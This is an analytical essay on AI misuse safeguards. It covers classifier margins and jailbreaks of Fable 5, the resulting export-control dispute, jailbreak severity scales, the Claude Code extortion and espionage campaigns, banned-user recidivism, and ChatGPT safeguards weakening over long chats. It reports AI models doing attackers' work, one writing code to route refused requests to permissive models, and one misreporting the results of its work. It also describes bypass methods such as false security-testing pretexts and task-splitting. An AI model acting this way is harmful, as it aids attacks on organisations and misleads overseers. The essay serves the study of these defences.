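Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. As a safety margin, they also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

A simple model shows why a developer would want a safety margin. Suppose the classifier estimates each request's true level of danger with some random error. If it blocks only requests it estimates to be above the danger line, a request exactly on the line gets through half the time. If the developer lowers the cut-off by a margin $m$, the same request gets through only when the classifier underestimates its danger by more than $m$. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin of one standard deviation cuts the chance from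 50% to about 16%, and a margin of two cuts it to about 2%. The drawback is that the system also blocks harmless requests that fall between the cut-off and the danger line.

The margin also absorbs some jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak disguises requests so that the classifier underestimates their danger by an amount $j$. Write $d$ for the danger line, and leave out the random error. A request with true danger $x$ gets through when $x - j < d - m$, or

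$$x < d - (m - j).$$

If $j$ is smaller than $m$, the classifier has failed, but everything that gets through is still below the danger line. If $j$ is larger than $m$, some dangerous requests get through as well. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and on June 30 it considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be of the first, minor kind.

Real jailbreaks don't shift every request by the same amount. One might disguise a single dangerous request extremely well and leave the rest unchanged, and a wide margin offers little protection against that.

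Whether the Amazon finding stayed inside the margin is also debatable. Anthropic's list counts finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can already do it, which covers that part of the finding. But the list classes exploit development as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Read literally, this means Fable 5 produced one output that its classifiers should have blocked as more than a precaution. Anthropic does allow that minor jailbreaks sometimes reach "ambiguously harmful behavior", and a demonstration exploit that Haiku 4.5 can also write poses little danger. Still, calling the jailbreak "minor" then depends on a judgement about how dangerous the output was, which the categories alone can't settle.

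The safety margin makes Fable 5 less useful to its users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testers counted its refusals as failures. Its rank dropped from second to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards redirected the work to Opus 4.8.

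The science result probably has more to do with biology than with hacking, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and in its own tests about 85% fewer biology questions went to a weaker model. The margin is therefore partly a way to release a model earlier, with cruder filters than the developer would like.

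### The case for the shutdown

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, set out the government's case in a social media post the day after the order. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), he said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." Anthropic had not mentioned any such request in its statement the previous day.

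Sacks said that neither the partner nor the government shared Anthropic's view that the jailbreak wasn't serious. He argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly call a bypass of safeguards on the same abilities unimportant. He said the government had issued the order reluctantly, denied that it was connected to the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic, and said the controls could end quickly once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also backed the order, saying that the security of soldiers, defence suppliers and critical infrastructure mattered more than revenue or a valuation before a stock-market listing.

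Other officials complained about how Anthropic had behaved before the order. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, drawing on Axios reporting, describes two of these complaints. One was that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the review body that the June 2 executive order on AI called for, although that process was supposedly voluntary. The other was that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. Anthropic says it had announced this openly, so the second complaint makes sense only if officials thought such a known risk should have stopped the release.

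Later in the month, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* describes the comparison as a tacit defence of the hard line.

The government also has an argument that doesn't depend on how serious Amazon's test flaws were. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only safeguards keep the public from accessing abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. thezvi, who opposed the order, compares the jailbreak to a bear that escapes its cage and eats two flowers. The bear did no harm this time, but the cage failed. Officials on June 12 could not be sure how much further the technique would go, and a few days without a new model would do much less harm than an attack on a power grid.

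Thezvi answers that an experiment could show whether Fable 5 gives attackers an advantage. It would use valuable software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the software through Fable 5 with the Amazon technique, and their results would be compared with those of people using the weaker models.

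This would have been a much better test than the comparison Anthropic published, and Anthropic didn't report one like it in its June 30 post. The published results show that the demonstration was harmless, but they don't establish whether the technique was harmless too.

Even so, thezvi thinks that the White House needs the power to take a model like Fable offline for a good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

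### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied with the order and disputed it on three grounds: the finding was minor, the standard was unworkable and the process was unfair.

On severity, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that people who defend computer systems use the same level of capability from other models every day without needing a bypass. Nobody had shown Anthropic a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result.

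Anthropic argued that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak justifies recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". This argument looks strong because the US government let the general release of GPT-5.6 go ahead even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks. The timing was different, since OpenAI could work on repairs before general release, while Anthropic's model was already in public use. But AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of the same kind, so a strict rule would have been hard on OpenAI too.

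Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but should do so under a statute, through a transparent procedure based on technical facts. The letter Anthropic received gave no specific details of the security concern.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris and Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. According to The Decoder, they argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. If Moussouris was right that no other outside expert had read the Amazon paper, the other signatures are evidence of what such models can generally do, but they don't independently confirm what Fable 5 did in the experiment.

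The order also went well beyond the problem. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but Glasswing's defenders lost access to Mythos 5 as well. Thezvi worries that the order shut out AISI, one of the teams that had tested Fable 5 before launch, and reports that the US refused a British request for an exemption. If officials were worried that nobody knew how far the technique went, it was strange to exclude some of the people best placed to find out.

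### The return and the price of the new classifier

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced its own restoration of Fable 5 in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

In return, Anthropic had promised to look proactively for security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed these promises in a letter that The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes from Reuters. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks the agreement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

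Anthropic had also trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A user could still get through by trying repeatedly, as the earlier calculation showed, but Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

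Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about overblocking at the first launch. Dangerous requests are so rare in ordinary coding that even a low false-alarm rate could mean most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million coding requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (all invented figures). It would block 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

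Fable 5 users therefore bear the drawbacks of a repair to something that Anthropic maintains was never dangerous. Sacks could reply that the repair took about two weeks, so asking for it was reasonable.

Much of the evidence that the problem was small and is now fixed comes from Anthropic alone, including the comparison with named weaker models and the 99% figure. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Even if this account is accurate, it concerns the safeguards as a whole and doesn't mean that CAISI accepted Anthropic's assessment of the Amazon finding.

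The government's own statements confirmed less than that. Lutnick wrote in his June 30 letter that Anthropic had "taken steps" with the government to address the models' risks, Hürriyet Daily News reports. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither statement withdraws the claim that the jailbreak was serious.

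Independent testing supports one of Anthropic's claims, that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 are hard to find. FAR.AI tested the model with 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques and found no universal jailbreaks, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

### Two scales for grading jailbreaks

On July 2, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: none or "Informational" (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It says it will start putting preliminary protections in place against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

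In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cyber jailbreaks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two proposals strikingly similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it contributed to the new version.

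Each scale scores a jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what the attacker gains, and two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

| Axis | Low and high ends in Anthropic's draft | Low and high ends in the Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0: no improvement on existing models or tools. 3: attacks as capable as those of the model without safeguards |
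| Breadth, or capability scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability. High: works across different targets or techniques | 0: works for one action or target and won't adapt. 3: works in at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of weaponisation, or of deployment | Low: needs skilled prompting and many retries. High: works on the first or second try | 0: an expert has to steer it. 3: a novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
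| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Full score: already public, or nearly as easy to find | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

Both systems add the scores to reach an overall rating. Adding may seem odd when the levels are supposed to rise exponentially, but the two fit together. Let $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ be the four scores, and suppose that each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same factor $c$. Then

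$$\text{risk} \propto c^{\,g+b+w+d},$$

so adding points amounts to multiplying risks.

The formula alone would overrate jailbreaks with zero capability gain. For example, a famous, easy-to-use prompt that gets a model to recite attacks from a beginner's textbook would score highly for breadth, ease and discoverability, and the sum would make it look dangerous even though it gives an attacker nothing new. Anthropic's draft therefore stops the scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, which also keeps the other axes from making a useless jailbreak look serious. The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

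*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a well-known way to attack databases, gets CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

In Anthropic's draft, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance when no fix is possible soon or when another open weakness makes the jailbreak more dangerous. This is a sensible protection against a developer downplaying its own problem, but a developer that wanted a low grade could still argue for zero capability gain. Scoring would then stop before producing a total, so the rule against lowering the level would not apply.

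### The Amazon finding and Log4Shell on the scale

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding scores CJS-0. Every weaker model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, and several found the same vulnerabilities, so the capability gain is zero. The finding would also score zero for capability gain in the Forum's framework.

An official who agreed with Sacks would score the capability gain above zero and go on to the other axes. Breadth would also score above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities, though all in one kind of task. Ease of weaponisation would score near the middle, since the prompting took little skill but the researchers had to build the test scripts by hand.

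The jailbreak's discoverability score would depend on the date. It would be zero while Amazon and the government kept the method confidential, and the maximum once Moussouris and others had published it during the argument over the shutdown. The dispute therefore raised the jailbreak's severity on this axis, although neither the method nor the model had changed.

A severity scale would not have ended the dispute in June, because the two sides disagreed about the most important axis, which is what Fable 5 can do with this technique that other tools can't. But it would have narrowed the dispute to that question, which thezvi's experiment would test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites the shutdown in arguing that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous. That may well be true, but the shutdown is poor evidence for it because it shows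 how worried officials were, not what an attacker could have done.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a huge number of programs relied on. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at that time, and assumes that no other tool could have. The capability gain would then be very high, because the output would match an expert's work and misuse would have severe consequences.

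If the jailbreak worked only for this one flaw, though, its breadth score would be zero, and if a trusted researcher had kept the method confidential, its discoverability score would be zero too. The total could then be fairly modest for one of the worst software flaws on record. The power to raise the level is useful here, and Anthropic's draft lists a flaw of this kind as one of the cases for using it.

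A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is graded CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing. The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the available tools differ.

### When a grade falls because rivals improve

The moving baseline is most reasonable for Log4Shell. The tools that lowered its grade also help defenders find and fix the flaw, so the real danger fell too.

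The grade can also fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose a jailbreak unlocks a dangerous ability in a guarded model, and then a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The capability gain from the jailbreak drops to zero, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The least careful developer could therefore set the baseline for grading everyone else's safeguard failures. FAR.AI's results suggest that this could easily happen. The same attacks produced no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 but hundreds in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

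An invented example shows how this can mislead. Of 100 people who attempt an attack, 5 succeed without AI, and 20 succeed if they can jailbreak either of two equally capable models. If only one developer repairs its model, attackers use the other, and 20 still succeed. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its own jailbreak adds no successful attacks, even though repairing both models would prevent 15.

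Ratings for ordinary software flaws mostly avoid this problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a base score that doesn't fall because a competitor's product has the same weakness. Tom's Hardware describes the Forum's framework as a rough equivalent of CVSS for jailbreaks, but the two systems differ on this point. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons on grading jailbreaks in the long history of CVSS and related systems.

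There is a decent defence of the moving baseline. Developers have limited time, so they should first address jailbreaks that give attackers something new. Under a fixed baseline, a jailbreak would still be rated critical long after free tools could do the same thing. A low grade also doesn't prevent a fix. Anthropic fixed the Amazon bypass even though it believed attackers gained nothing from it, but its model was offline until the government was satisfied.

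The problem is that a single score measures both how much danger a jailbreak adds and how badly a safeguard failed. The added danger depends on what other tools attackers can use, but the severity of the failure depends on what the safeguard was supposed to block, regardless of what rivals offer. The top of the Forum's capability axis is closer to measuring the failure, since it compares a jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards, while the bottom compares it with other tools. If a rival has caught up, a complete bypass of every safeguard could fit the descriptions of both a three and a zero.

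Publishing the two measurements separately would remove the conflict. A narrower change would count only what rival models can do without a jailbreak, so that a jailbreak of one model could no longer lower the capability gain measured for a jailbreak of another. Anthropic came close to this in June, when it stressed that other models could find Amazon's flaws without a bypass, but its draft measures gain against "comparable publicly deployed resources" without specifying whether jailbroken models count. Even with that change, a single capable model released without safeguards would reduce the capability gain to zero for every other model.

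## Claude Code: intrusions that Anthropic found after the fact

The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 was an experiment and hurt nobody. In 2025, criminals and spies had already used Claude Code, running Anthropic's older models, to attack real organisations. Claude Code is a coding tool that takes instructions in ordinary language and can write and run programs. Anthropic disclosed two such campaigns that year, which it calls GTG-2002 and GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for people it has observed abusing AI. In both campaigns, the attackers got into victims' networks before Anthropic stopped them.

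### GTG-2002: theft and extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen material included patient records, bank details, Social Security numbers and documents covered by US arms-export rules.

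Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, helped the criminal break in and collect passwords, and wrote malware disguised as ordinary software. It then sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Anthropic gave no percentage for the model's share of the work, and its descriptions vary. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview relayed in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November, when Anthropic had a more autonomous case for comparison, it was saying that humans had remained "very much in the loop". These descriptions leave very different impressions, but both can be true if one person gave the orders and the model carried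 them out.

Refusal training failed because the criminal gave Claude Code a cover story about authorised security testing, which the model could not check. Monitoring also failed to stop the thefts, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it eventually noticed them. The company banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners, and began developing a classifier for this type of activity, which suggests that its existing classifiers covered such activity poorly.

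### GTG-1002: espionage

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

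The group had built a program around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude working at once. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it extracted. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

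Anthropic reported that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes.

The attackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for security firms and by splitting the work into small tasks, so that each request looked legitimate by itself. The sustained activity eventually set off an alert in Anthropic's monitoring. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and started building a system to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

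Claude also made mistakes that got in the attackers' way. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so someone had to check its results.

### Doubts about the November report

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. He also expected existing defences to catch the attackers' tools, which were mostly open source.

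The first complaint is correct and important. Anthropic named no victims either, so outsiders can't link the campaign to a known group or test the claim that China was behind it. Sharing information privately with the authorities and industry partners may have protected people, but it doesn't let anyone else check the account.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such reliable work from models that refuse or frustrate everyone else. The work may not have been reliable. Most of the roughly 30 targets apparently weren't breached, and a program can discard failures and try again with little effort, so an attacker can do plenty of damage even with a model that is often wrong.

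The 80% to 90% figure is harder to defend, because it depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's two examples, people account for about 1% to 14% of the combined working time. However, people made nearly all the critical decisions. Some of the automation also came from the attackers' own program, which kept track of the attack and moved it from one stage to the next. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. A rate of several requests per second is good evidence that no human was typing them, but it doesn't show whether Claude or the attackers' program decided what to do next.

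Anthropic also had to correct the request rate the day after publication, from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, so the mistake doesn't undermine the case that the intrusions were automated. But it was unfortunate, because outsiders had to take the report on trust.

Anthropic has since compared the campaign with other misuse of Claude in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated medium-risk. Guru, Moix and Klein argue that it differed because the AI chained the steps together and acted on the results. This claim is more precise than the percentage, but it also comes from Anthropic, and Klein led the team that investigated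 the campaign. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes indicators for many new cases, which meets Beaumont's objection for those cases but not for GTG-1002.

### Why neither case touched a capability threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was in force during both campaigns. It had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It listed cyber operations as an ability that needed more investigation but set no level at which Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards, so neither campaign could cross a threshold. Both broke Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic responded under that policy, mainly with bans.

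The intrusions don't show that Anthropic broke its framework, but they aren't evidence that the framework worked either, since it hardly covered them. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic kept its commitments would find no violations in a year when attackers used its product to help break into government agencies.

A defender of the framework would reply that it exists to prevent catastrophes, and that theft, extortion and spying were common long before AI. This argument fits GTG-2002, which was a serious crime but not a catastrophe. It fits GTG-1002 less well, because someone could presumably use the same methods to damage a chemical plant instead of copying its files.

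A cyber threshold also might not have changed the verdict. Two thresholds recur in other companies' frameworks, one for models that help novices carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that carry out whole attacks without human direction. The GTG-1002 group was well resourced, and people approved the main steps of its attacks, so a developer could have argued that the case met neither threshold. GTG-2002 comes closer to the first, but Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled the criminal was.

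If a threshold had applied, Anthropic might have had different safeguards in place before the attacks. The identity checks in METR's template might have deterred a lone extortionist, though a state agency can probably obtain convincing documents. The template's other requirements are close to what Anthropic was already doing, which didn't prevent either campaign.

Anthropic's framework did have a threshold for biology, which allows a partial comparison. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of Anthropic's weakest, which Anthropic judged gave limited help. This is some evidence that safeguards built for a named threshold can restrict a determined user, even though they didn't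 keep the researcher off the service. The comparison is imperfect because the biology case came later, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards. In two other cases, the biology classifier did little to stop work on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds.

### What developers counted in 2026

Developers' threat reports mix collections of cases with a few statistics, and the statistics rarely measure the same thing.

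The largest count of cyber misuse comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Four-fifths of them had misused Claude Code. The most common activity was developing malware or other attack tools. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

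The researchers included only those accounts banned by Anthropic for cyber misuse that had enough detail to classify. This probably favours long or careless operations over brief or well-hidden ones. Their risk score measures how worrying an account looks, not whether an attack succeeded.

Anthropic's September report is broader. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes spying, scams, influence campaigns, weapons development and attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers. The report is mostly a selection of cases, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, which "aren't typical misuse". It gives no total number of bans. One of its few figures with a clear scope comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

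The September cases suggest that the methods used in 2025 have spread. Anthropic says that every class of attacker it investigated now uses GTG-1002's approach, and that free software reproduces much of it. For example, a single French-speaking hacktivist tried to break into 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and got into at least 14. Anthropic linked another operation, against Ukrainian and other European governments, to Russian state espionage. The operation's AI agents automatically rebuilt malware whenever security software started to recognise it.

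Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network may include many accounts or only a few, so this count can't be used to determine whether ChatGPT or Claude attracts more misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes OpenAI's February 2026 report, which covers romance scammers, fake law firms and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, though the same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation, which used invented American and Chinese-immigrant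 personas.

OpenAI and Anthropic also interpret their findings differently. In October 2025, OpenAI said that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic agrees that the attacks it saw were familiar, but argues that speed and cheap labour have changed who can carry them out. This seems right for attacks where labour was the main obstacle, because someone who can now attack 40 organisations alone is more dangerous even without new techniques.

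Google also published a threat tracker in 2026. Anthropic cites it for its coverage of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation differs from the break-ins here because its main victim is the developer whose model gets copied.

None of this gives an overall rate of misuse. Calculating one would require knowing how many accounts each developer examined, how many it banned in total and how long the misuse had lasted before the bans. Anthropic gives durations for some cases, such as a month-long hacktivist campaign, but no average.

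### Where banned users go

For GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, Anthropic doesn't say whether the people it banned came back. Later cases show that others certainly do.

In May 2026, Anthropic shut down accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the virologists wanted help with research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The operator returned "within days", and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that more permissive models received the biology requests Claude would refuse. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

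Other users prepared for bans. One person producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. At the invented rates used earlier, 29 accounts would raise a persistent user's chance of success from about 17% to over 99%. When Anthropic banned a large pool of fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

The hacktivist relied on stolen API keys, the codes that let customers' software use Claude. An attacker with a stolen key appears to be the customer who owns it, and that customer pays for the attacker's usage. Banning the account cuts off the customer, while the attacker can switch to another key. Identity checks don't help much either, because the real customer may already have passed them.

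OpenAI has also seen malicious users return. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, lists one influence campaign under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity", and its October report describes another repeat operation, probably of Russian origin. In 2026, OpenAI told Anthropic about users returning to its service, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign on Claude.

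Some people use several companies' models from the start, so a ban by one developer may not hinder them much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese influence operator. People also move between models from the same developer. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic says they chose these because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

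Bans can still be worthwhile because they interrupt work, force people to buy new access and sometimes expose a whole group. But they can't undo what the model has already helped to build. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but had no effect on the surveillance.

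### What detected cases reveal about undetected ones

A detected case proves that a kind of misuse is possible, and the number of detected cases sets a minimum for the total. Estimating the actual total requires some idea of how many cases the developer misses.

If $N$ accounts misuse a service and the developer catches each with probability $p$, it will detect about

$$D = pN.$$

If detected misuse, $D$, doubles, readers can't tell from the published counts whether misuse itself doubled or the developer found twice as large a share of the same amount.

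Percentages have the same weakness. Suppose the developer catches serious misuse with probability $p_s$ and minor misuse with probability $p_m$. Then

$$\frac{\text{serious cases detected}}{\text{minor cases detected}} = \frac{p_s}{p_m} \times \frac{\text{serious cases}}{\text{minor cases}}.$$

In the study of 832 accounts, the ratio of serious to minor cases rose from about 0.5 to 1.28, counting medium risk and above as serious. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching serious misuse relative to minor misuse, that would explain the entire rise, even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

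Better detection is a plausible explanation for some of the rise. Anthropic began building new detection tools after GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, and any that were running by early 2026 would have affected mainly the second half of the study. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also point out that more users were asking for help inside victims' networks, but better detection of that work would produce the same pattern. Some of the rise is probably real, since models improved a lot over the year, but the data can't show how much.

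Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in its September review. Fable 5's stricter cyber classifiers may explain much of this, and Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable 5 supports that explanation. But the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months the review covers, and the most skilled attackers are the most likely to go undetected.

Outside tips are useful here because they reveal cases that the developer missed. Besides OpenAI's tip about Kenya, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. With enough tips, a developer could estimate the number of undetected cases using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose Anthropic finds 100 operations by itself and outsiders independently report 20, of which Anthropic already knew about 5 (all invented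 figures). Anthropic's own detection then caught 5 out of 20, or a quarter, which suggests a total of about

$$\frac{100 \times 20}{5} = 400$$

operations. Only 115 of them would be known. The estimate assumes that Anthropic and the outsiders find cases independently, which is doubtful because both are more likely to notice careless operators. In that case the overlap would be too large and the true total would be higher than 400. Anthropic credits individual tips in its case studies, but it doesn't publish the overlap that this calculation needs.

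## ChatGPT: safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Some of ChatGPT's safeguards can fail even when the user, unlike the people in Anthropic's threat reports, isn't trying to get past them. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress. It wrote that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

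On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death by suicide that April. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues that he broke its terms of use, which forbid users from getting around its safeguards.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions, to respond with empathy, and to direct people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the US. Classifiers are supposed to block answers that go against this training, with stronger protection for minors. In very long sessions, ChatGPT also suggests taking a break.

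In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also disclosed that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was. The two weaknesses make each other worse, because the classifiers are meant to catch what the model's training fails to prevent.

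The problem can also extend beyond one conversation. ChatGPT's ability to refer back to earlier chats makes it harder to keep the safeguards consistent, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). OpenAI said it was researching how the model could respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

The post doesn't give failure rates for conversations of different lengths, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards start to weaken after fifty messages or several thousand.

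### Why length matters

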